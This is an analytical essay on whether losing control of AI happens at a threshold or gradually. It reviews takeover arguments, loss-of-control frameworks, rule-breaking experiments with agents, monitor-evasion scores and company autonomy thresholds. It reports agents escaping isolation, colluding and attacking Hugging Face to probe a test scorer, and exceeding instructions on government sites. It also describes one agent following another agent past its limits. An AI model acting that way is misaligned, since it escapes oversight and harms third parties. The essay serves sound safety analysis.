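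In a comment on the reply, Collier grants that the case may be plausible without a discontinuity, but can't see how it could be certain. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar objection in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. Defenders of the book say that present safety work is insufficient rather than irrelevant. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that it is insufficient, given that AI will help with the work and people may gain extra time. He considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%. Both objections succeed against the claim that doom is nearly certain, but neither shows that there is no point of no return.

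### Would smaller failures come first?

The best reason for optimism is that people would probably see lesser disasters before a fatal one. The *non-review* expects companies to give each generation of AI somewhat more responsibility than the last, as an employee rises from intern to manager. A successful takeover could be the first visible sign of trouble only if every generation hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The reviewer thinks it much more likely that humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all". Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards incrementally along with their models.

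AI systems might hide their intentions only after they become good at it. A commenter on the *non-review* supposes that hostile AIs above some capability level X can reliably avoid detection, but could take over together only at a much higher level Y. People could then catch and study only the hostile AIs below X, but their methods would have to keep working up to Y. In that case slow progress would help less than it seems to, because much of it would take place between X and Y, where people see only good behaviour.

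Early takeover attempts would be informative, but each would be dangerous. If impatient AIs try to take over whenever they have a 10% chance, the first attempt will probably fail and give people a very clear warning. But after seven such attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 52%. Learning from these failures would be useful only if people learned almost everything they needed from the first one or two.

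In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would learn even that much. After the Apollo 1 fire killed its crew in 1967, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. The warnings may also be too mild, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would destroy less than a tenth of the planet.

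People could also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that companies might call for better AI to defend against the next one. They also point out that governments did not ban the riskiest virus research after COVID, although a lab accident was a possible cause.

In August 2025, the response to AI's warning signs was described as "a collective shrug". That is no longer accurate, since Amodei, Musk and Altman all backed a slowdown after the attack on Hugging Face in 2026. Yet METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast that autumn as it had before, so people had noticed the warning but had not yet acted on it very effectively. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old assumption of no meaningful warnings now looks weaker, but that almost nobody is working out what to do when one comes.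 *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers possible warnings such as pandemics and cyberattacks, and finds it quite plausible that none will lead to an adequate response.

How long people can safely wait for clearer evidence depends on how suddenly a dangerous system could appear. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that nobody could wait for proof if a company might accidentally create superintelligence overnight, but calls the claim that this could happen the weakest part of the book it reviews. It still considers it outrageous that companies are trying to build superintelligence at all.

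### Defences and alliances

Better defences could move the point of no return. Kraus notes that Sable, the fictional AI that takes over the world in the book, would have had a much harder time if its developer had heeded warning signs and protected the model's weights, or if biology laboratories had been more secure. Cheap, fast AI models could also monitor more capable ones by reading their outputs, emails and memories.

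Kraus adds that a hostile superintelligence might face billions of other capable agents. Whether they would help people depends on how independently they decide. Suppose a conspiracy needs every member to keep quiet, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. Ten members who decide independently would all keep quiet about 60% of the time, and a hundred only about 0.6%. But copies of one model, given the same information, may all make the same choice, so the chance that they all keep quiet could stay near 95% however many there were.

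Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that superintelligences could police one another, because people would again have only one try at making the arrangement work. Their book mentions the possibility of thousands of superhuman AIs "all waiting against a calculated day" when a change of strategy would succeed. The calculation above suggests that this danger is serious if most agents are copies of a few models, and much smaller if they have different goals and people reward those that report a plot. A point of no return therefore can't be a property of one model, since the same model might succeed or fail depending on whether other AIs helped or opposed it.

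For the same reason, a task horizon can't show where that point is. A deliberate takeover would presumably be a very long project, so agents would probably need a long horizon. If it took 10,000 hours of expert work that nobody could split up, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would have essentially no chance under Toby Ord's model. The horizon would have to double eight more times to give the agent even odds, which would take nearly two and a half years at the current rate. The 10,000 hours are only an illustration, and a large group of agents that could divide the work might manage with a much shorter horizon. Even an agent with a long enough horizon would also need hostile goals, access to important systems and the ability to beat opponents who adapt, none of which METR's tasks measure.

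### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI attempting to seize it. In a 2019 essay, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, described a world in which people give AI goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, instead of what they want, such as less crime. The measured results keep improving while people gradually lose their ability to correct course. In his other scenario, AI systems that seek influence become part of important institutions, and a crisis such as a war sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover.

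The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls sudden catastrophes decisive and those that build up gradually accumulative. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses this distinction and gives a historical parallel for each kind. For sudden loss of control, the parallel is the Chilean coup of 1973, which overthrew Salvador Allende's government six months after his coalition had increased its share of the vote. For the gradual kind, it is the "flash crash" of May 2010, which followed a years-long move to automated trading. Interacting trading programs helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes.

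The flash crash illustrates slow build-up and sudden collapse, but not a point of no return, because prices rebounded in less than half an hour. An accumulative catastrophe would become permanent if society lost whatever allows it to recover, such as people who can still do the work when the machines fail.

In their 2025 work on gradual disempowerment, Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power gradually. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplied most of the labour, institutions would have less reason to look after people, and people would have less power to make them do so. This process requires no hostile goals or secret plan. Chin traces it from widespread use of AI to workers who can no longer afford to meet their basic needs.

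Gradual disempowerment need not have a sharp point of no return. Switching the systems off might do more harm each year, at first reducing national income by a few percent and eventually threatening the food supply. If loss of control is defined as a state from which recovery is impossible or extremely costly, people could reach it without any moment when they could have said that control was gone. This could happen even with agents that had quite short horizons, provided there were enough of them and nobody remembered how to do the work.

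## How much of the risk depends on deployment?

People could become that dependent on agents with short horizons only if they gave the agents enough important work and stopped checking it. Cases like this are the main support for the continuum view. The danger depends on an agent's abilities and on what it can access, what it is allowed to do and who monitors it. People control access, permissions and monitoring much more directly than an agent's abilities or goals.

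### Degrees of lost control

For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reviewed 130 works on the effects of future AI progress. They found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control events into three degrees by how much harm they do and how hard they are to contain. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is easy to contain, as when OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, for example through extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four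 were strict. The line between a deviation and a bounded loss is $1.4 billion of damage, adapted from a US government threshold for national-level disasters. Stix and colleagues warn that none of their boundaries is exact.

The scale used by Stix and colleagues rates events by degree, which suits the continuum view, but it can't distinguish the case that matters most to the threshold view. It uses a single cost estimate for both how bad an event is and how hard it is to stop. A few dozen self-replicating agents that nobody could find might have cost their victims only thousands of dollars so far, so they would count as a deviation.

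Apollo's argument for managing an agent's surroundings starts from uncertainty about dangerous abilities. Researchers don't agree on which abilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, which skills make up those abilities, or at what level any of them becomes dangerous. For example, they disagree about whether an agent that acquires resources and adapts must also be able to copy itself. Until they settle such questions, any precise capability threshold for loss of control would be a guess.

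Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on three things that people already decide whenever they deploy an agent: its deployment context, affordances and permissions. They define deployment context narrowly, as what job the agent does and where. An agent that transcribes old documents for an army presents a different risk from one that helps choose targets. Affordances are what the agent can technically reach, such as an email account or the internet, and permissions are what it may do there. For instance, an agent might be able to open a social network but have permission only to read posts, not publish them.

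This is a good reason to begin with access and permissions, but it isn't evidence against a threshold.

### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) treats autonomy as a choice the developer makes, separate from what the agent can do. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The same model can work at several of these levels. For example, a coding agent's user is an approver if the agent asks before running each command, but an observer if it works overnight and leaves a log to read in the morning. The overnight arrangement is more tempting when an agent can handle longer tasks, but somebody still has to choose it.

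Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues, all then at Hugging Face, argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people grows as they hand more control to AI agents. They describe this risk as a continuum, but conclude that developers should not build the agents at its far end, which write and run their own code without human constraints.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. A program that beats every chess grandmaster is very capable but has no such power. They argue that people can limit the power of AI systems even if they can't limit the systems' capability. They also expect companies to be reluctant to hand important decisions to a system that hasn't proved reliable on less important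 ones.

Figures on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, suggest that people extend an agent's autonomy gradually. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. These figures measure the agent's running time, so they aren't comparable with METR's horizons, which measure how long tasks take humans. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and habits mattered as well as the models' abilities. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so many of them had apparently moved from approving every action to watching for problems.

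That is a sensible way to supervise a capable assistant. It also means that permissions and ability tend to rise together, because people give more freedom to agents that have served them well. A deployer who could tightly restrict a very able agent may have little desire to.

### When an agent loses track of the rules

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent with an ordinary task comes to take actions it isn't authorized to take. The team, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, built simulated workplaces covering 16 kinds of work, from sorting email to running databases, and tested five models in them over a total of 1,800 runs. The task was always legitimate, nobody tried to trick the agent, and there was always a permitted way to finish.

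The experiment imitates a common weakness of agents on long tasks. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it replaces older text with a summary. The summary usually keeps the goal and the progress so far, but it may drop a rule such as "wait for the release owner's approval". Ying and colleagues deliberately left such rules out of the summary in half of the main study's runs. They also varied whether the forbidden action was technically possible and whether the agent was under time pressure or similar strain.

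They counted a loss of control whenever an agent took an unauthorised action that had an effect in the simulation. This is a much narrower event than the one the *International AI Safety Report* describes, and every case would be a deviation on Apollo's scale. The main study had 300 runs in each condition:

| Agent could see the rules | Forbidden action was possible | Runs with a loss of control |
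|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| No | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

The two zeros were guaranteed, because an agent can't take a forbidden action that doesn't exist. The informative comparison is between 9% and 55%. Pressure mattered less, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the rules were missing and the action was possible.

The team then tested agents under pressure in ten new kinds of work, with the rules missing and the forbidden action available. The agents broke the rules in 62% of runs. When the team restored the rules and changed nothing else, the agents broke them in none of 250 runs. In four of these kinds of work, the team also tested summaries of the agent's notes. Agents broke the rules in 87% of runs when the summary left the rules out and in none when it kept them, so shortening the notes did no harm as long as the rules were included.

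"Loss of control" overstates what happened here. If an employee restores an old version of a program because nobody mentioned that the release owner had to approve it, the employee has not escaped anyone's control. The experiment does show that changing a model's surroundings, without changing the model, can take unauthorised actions from none of the runs to most of them. It can't show how often real summaries lose rules, since the researchers removed them deliberately. It also suggests a simple fix, which is to store the rules where no summary can delete them.

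Finding no violations does not prove that the true rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, a set of 250 independent runs would still show no violations about 8% of the time, and a company that ran a thousand such tasks a day would average ten violations a day. With the rules missing, the rate in the ten new kinds of work also varied by model, from 30% for the most careful to 92% for the least careful. By kind of work, it ranged from 20% when agents were granting people access to systems to 100% when they were repairing a faulty software release.

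### Differences between models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, looked for the source of such differences by giving 13 models 29 sets of tests. They scored each model on three factors: its tendency to pursue goals that people don't want, its ability to do harm, and its ability to evade monitoring. The overall score is the product of the three, so a very capable model can score low if it has little tendency to misbehave or hide what it does.

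They compared the scores with the models' behaviour in 400 simulated cases. An agent failed a case if it achieved a harmful objective and an older model monitoring it did not notice. Across models, the correlation between score and average failure rate was 0.84, so the score accounted for about 70% of the variation. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.54 to 0.95. For a particular model in a particular scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57, and the score accounted for only about a third of the variation. General tests thus predict fairly well how a model compares with other models, but predict much less well what it will do in a given situation.

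Ability alone didn't explain the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar scores for harmful abilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, and Huang and colleagues trace the difference to how the models responded to monitoring. Most models were good at recognising that they were being monitored, but scored much lower for sabotage and for hiding their abilities. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised monitoring well but was much less willing than Gemini 3 Pro to act against it. Larger models tended to have higher overall scores, but among the most capable models the ranking no longer followed ability, which counts against the view that misbehaviour rises steadily with capability. However, a strong agent that rarely misbehaves may do more damage on those occasions than a weak one that misbehaves constantly.

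In one test on a Qwen model, changing the model helped more than changing the monitor. Extra training against the model's worst tendencies cut the failure rate from 32% to 25%, while telling the monitor which tricks to expect cut it to 30%. Doing both cut it to 22%. The comparison is a little unfair to monitoring, because the monitor received better information but no additional powers.

A more serious weakness of these simulations is that some agents had instructions to misbehave. In one case, the agent was under orders to keep a hidden copy of a malicious program that it was supposed to destroy. The failure rates therefore partly measure obedience to harmful instructions, which is a real problem but a different one from agents misbehaving on their own initiative. An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently in real use. Researchers can isolate a cause in an artificial setting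 by changing one thing and holding the rest constant, but they can't use that setting to measure how often the cause occurs in real use.

Neither Ying's team nor Huang's varied only the length of the task, so their studies don't directly test whether agents misbehave more on longer work. Some results hint that they do. When Huang and colleagues let three Qwen models reason before answering, the models' scores for unwanted goals rose by between 18% and 33%. The Tencent experiment also suggests a mechanism, which is that rules can get lost in summaries. If each summary has a 2% chance of losing a particular rule, the chance that the rule is gone is 18% after ten summaries and 64% after fifty. Under that assumption, risk rises steadily with length, without a sudden jump, and storing the rules separately would stop the rise.

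### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported more than 17,000 events in the company's log of the attackers' actions.

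METR concluded that the agents, which were trying to pass a test, attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. The agents that caused most of the trouble also used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and some turned to riskier methods the longer they reasoned. This is probably the best evidence from real events that persistence on long tasks is dangerous, although the effect of persistence is hard to separate here from the effect of impossible tasks.

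METR's account has limits. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

The agents in July ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to see their full abilities. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during such an evaluation, and found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses. The model is the same in both cases, so its abilities can't explain the difference.

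If a hundredfold reduction had applied directly to the number of attackers, there would have been about seven instead of 700. Those seven would probably have achieved less than a hundredth as much, since METR found that the agents together reached goals that none could have reached alone. But a company can cancel a hundredfold reduction in the rate by running a hundred times as many agents. A reduction that large is also a favourable result that isn't guaranteed.

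The surroundings also included other agents. Some agents found the messages, judged the activity unethical and left. One hesitated over an action it recognised as unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. An evaluator who tested that agent alone might have concluded that it respected its limits.

### Two pauses

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in some training of models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Sam Altman said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

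A second, smaller escape followed on 20 September. An agent in training, which should have seen only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models.

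*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed another set of incidents. Over the summer, agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The agencies found no sign that anyone had obtained non-public information. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October in environments without internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026).

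The September escape did far less harm than the July one, but it is a bigger problem for people who rely on controlling an agent's surroundings, because it happened after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its isolation measures. A safety argument based on what an agent can reach depends on how well the developer knows what it can reach.

### Early warning or security failure?

OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" and says it showed that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, the Japanese edition of an essay for MIT Technology Review, Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argue instead that the hack was essentially a security failure. They say talk of a "rogue model" shifts blame from the company to its product and makes the product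 look more powerful.

Much of the evidence for their reading comes from OpenAI. In late May, staff noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realize how significant this was. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in this test. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

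*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which applies safety engineering methods to AI, says that a system can become hazardous if the controls around it are inadequate, even when every AI in it works exactly as trained. Gebru and Bender mention that Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, so the weakness was not limited to one company.

But poor security explains only part of the escape. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and combined them, and weaker agents in the same test would probably not have escaped. The escape required both capable agents and poor security, so evidence that one contributed isn't evidence against the other. Even if the operators are to blame for the poor security, an agent that escapes can still be dangerous.

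### Can an agent change its own surroundings?

The July agents give people who hold the threshold view a good reply to this evidence. They began with almost no access but ended with administrator rights on one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Feng and colleagues may be right that autonomy is a design choice, but these agents gained far more of it than anyone had chosen. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power also weakens if a capable enough agent can take power that nobody gave it.

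The reply applies to some protections more than others. Keeping the rules in view worked very well in the Tencent experiment, and ChatGPT's normal instructions probably account for part of OpenAI's hundredfold reduction. But instructions work only on an agent disposed to follow them, so they wouldn't stop one that was waiting for a chance to act against people, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Withholding a network connection doesn't require the agent's cooperation, but it fails if the agent finds another way out or persuades somebody to connect it.

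A simple calculation shows how such a barrier loses its value. Suppose an agent with full access would do 1,000 times as much expected harm as one with restricted access, and the restricted agent has some chance of obtaining full access by itself:

| Chance that the agent gets full access | Factor by which the restriction reduces expected harm |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 909 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 50% | 2 |

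The restriction has lost nine-tenths of its value by the time the agent can bypass it once in a hundred attempts, long before it can do so reliably. Protection therefore declines gradually as the chance of escape rises. The decline could still be fast in calendar time, because the chance of completing a long and difficult project can go from negligible to substantial within a few doublings of the task horizon.

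How capable an agent must be to get past a barrier depends on the barrier. Agents got through OpenAI's isolation in the summer of 2026, but the same agents might have made no progress against a computer with no outside connection. More capable models can also help defenders find gaps, and OpenAI is investing in using its own models to test its barriers continuously with simulated attacks. Whether barriers keep protecting people depends on whether attacks or defenses improve faster.

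Stix and colleagues largely accept the reply. They expect limits on access to help now and in the near future, but think growing economic and strategic rewards will tempt people to loosen them. Future systems might also manipulate users into granting more access, or get round the limits in unforeseen ways. They predict that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability to cause a loss of control and either has the access it needs or could obtain it by itself. From then on, either misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction could cause a disaster, and people would have to prevent both indefinitely through testing, monitoring and emergency plans. Stix and colleagues don't say at what level of ability this state would begin.

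## What happened when companies wrote autonomy thresholds into their commitments?

Nobody knows at what level of ability Apollo's "state of vulnerability" begins, but since 2023 several AI companies have promised to strengthen their safeguards if their models reach stated capabilities. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of these thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. The three years between the first promises and this announcement are the best available test of whether a company can set a threshold for dangerous autonomy and recognise in time that a model has reached it.

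### The logic of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, worked out the reasoning in two papers in 2024. In the second, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), he calls the capability that triggers the safeguards a tripwire. If the safeguards aren't ready when a model reaches the tripwire, the developer delays deployment or development.

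If-then commitments are attractive because nobody has to pay for the safeguards until they are needed. Protecting a model's weights against a determined government, for example, is expensive and takes a lot of preparation. Doing it too early slows useful technology unnecessarily, but a company that waits until the danger has arrived will finish too late. If-then commitments also let people with different expectations agree. Someone who thinks AI won't automate research for twenty years gives up almost nothing by promising to act when it does.

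By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would produce one. But the companies had explained little about how they chose their tripwires, so Karnofsky proposed criteria. A tripwire should correspond to a plausible threat that might arrive fairly soon and would require difficult safeguards. Without those safeguards, the threat would need to have a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or at least a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion. His six candidates cover chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, hacking, and the automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research, but not self-replication.

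Karnofsky's remaining criterion is that a tripwire should be described clearly enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could run in practice. For biological weapons, the AI might have to guide an amateur through a safe task that is as difficult as making a weapon. Most tests are far easier than that. A model that fails an easy test is clearly a long way from the tripwire, so the vagueness of phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's framework hardly mattered in 2024. Once a model passes the easy tests, they can't show whether it has reached the tripwire, and the answer depends on what the vague phrase means.

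The promise also needs a safety margin, because developers test their models only now and then. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The tests were meant to flag a model while it was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided being flagged could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be below that level.

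Such a buffer gives people less time when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If the pace doubles, so that effective compute grows 81-fold a year, it lasts about five. Engineers won't build safeguards twice as fast to match unless AI helps them as much as it helps the people building the models.

### From replication to research

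The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records how the company's line for autonomy moved:

| Version | Date | Line for autonomy | What reaching it led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Stricter safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A checkpoint for autonomous work, and a threshold for significantly advancing AI development | More tests and faster preparation at the checkpoint, stricter safeguards at the threshold |
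| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two research thresholds: automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating AI progress | Stricter safeguards for each |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Automated research and development | Anthropic's own plans, now separate from its advice to the industry |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubling the pace of progress | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic explained in 2024 that it had chosen replication as its first threshold in order to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that replication, at the level it first had in mind, didn't justify the next set of safeguards, so it dropped the threshold before any model had reached it.

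Anthropic's 2023 threshold was meant to catch roughly the sort of ability that Claude Opus 4.6 showed in Palisade's replication tests of May 2026. Whether Anthropic was right to drop the threshold depends on the argument about reproduction ratios, and Palisade's result supports both sides. The ability arrived less than three years after Anthropic wrote the policy, but agents have not spread through the internet.

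The 2024 checkpoint is the closest any of these policies came to using a task horizon. A model would reach it by being able to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Whether a model meets such a standard depends heavily on the success rate required, since GPT-5's 50% horizon was inside that range and its 80% horizon was far below it. The best agents' 50% horizons have since risen past eight hours, and the danger doesn't seem to have changed abruptly along the way. The checkpoint only had to prompt more testing, so this doesn't mean it failed.

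Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision. It still considered a precise buffer desirable, but thought the science of testing was too immature to determine its size. Instead of using fixed tests, the company would have to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the threshold. Those who wanted to go ahead therefore had the burden of proof, and the policy favoured caution if they couldn't tell where a model stood.

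### "Far more ambiguous than we anticipated"

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reviewed two and a half years of if-then commitments and reported some successes. The company had built better filters against requests for help with weapons because it had to comply, and it had put its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards into effect in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish such frameworks.

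But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and this mostly didn't happen. Anthropic found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Several times a model had clearly come close to a threshold, but nobody could say whether it had crossed it.

Anthropic's example is from biology rather than autonomy. Its models pass most of the quick, easy tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. When unsure, it applied the stricter safeguards, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking everyone else to do the same.

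Anthropic had a second reason for the rewrite. Its earlier policies promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It now argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the world might be less safe. Some of the protections it had in mind for later models might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

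Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are demanding, and Anthropic does not commit to following them alone. The argument about careless competitors is serious, although Anthropic admitted that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. Accepting that argument also removes the promise to stop, which is the hardest part of an if-then commitment to keep.

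### What counts as doubling the pace?

Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic can meet the threshold for automated research in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress. The new pace must be twice both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

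Anthropic explains "twice as fast" with an example. If computing power and software efficiency each used to triple every year, effective compute grew ninefold a year. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of that growth into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year rather than 18-fold.

The example also shows how slowly a doubling would become visible. After a month at the new pace, effective compute would be 20% higher than at the old one. The gap would take nearly four months to reach a factor of two, and by then the models' effective compute would have grown by a factor of four. A company whose measurements could be wrong by a factor of two would have to wait at least that long to be sure, and would then be making decisions about models several months out of date. This is a good reason for Anthropic to count a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes.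 But an expectation is much harder for outsiders to check than a measurement.

In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that AI doubling the speed of research would not meet the threshold if other factors, such as a shortage of new ideas, halved it. Its reason was that the two effects might continue to cancel out. The threshold is supposed to detect the beginning of dramatic self-improvement, and Anthropic conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

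This threshold fails Karnofsky's test for a good tripwire. There can be no limit eval for it, because even thorough testing of a model can't show how much AI has sped up the company's progress. Evaluators need several years of comparable scores and an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without AI. The other route, replacing all the researchers, could conceivably be tested. But a company would reach it very late, since it could be progressing several times as fast as before while still needing a few people for the hardest decisions.

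OpenAI and Google DeepMind also settled on research automation, but they set different thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "high" level if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "critical" level is fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy and self-replication only as areas for further research, without thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also has two levels. One is a substantial acceleration of AI progress over historical rates. The other is AI that can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost. OpenAI has since said it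 will rewrite its safety rules in response to the Hugging Face attack.

A threshold at twice the pace of progress is very far from one at five times the pace. On Cotra's assumptions, and before allowing for diminishing returns, AI would have to make researchers about nine times as fast to double the pace of overall progress, and 81 times as fast to quintuple it. The two companies' thresholds also have different consequences, since OpenAI promises to halt development at its critical level until adequate safeguards exist. The danger can't begin at both thresholds, and there is no particular reason to think it begins at either.

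### A factor of 1.97

In its second risk report of 2026, published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also disclosed an internal model that seemed more powerful than anything it sold and that it did not plan to release, though it was not slowing development in general.

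On research automation, Anthropic said in the public report that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up, but considered its AI models a key factor in the faster trend continuing since then.

METR compared this with the unredacted version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private report put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

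In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold. METR couldn't rule this out, though most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it yet.

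The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to be meaningful as a measurement. The confidence interval around METR's own October estimate extended well to either side of 2, so the true figure was about as likely to be above 2 as below it. The danger doesn't change between 1.97 and 2 either. The difference matters only because Anthropic had attached consequences to it, and because "less than a factor of two" gives the public a different impression from "about two, and possibly more".

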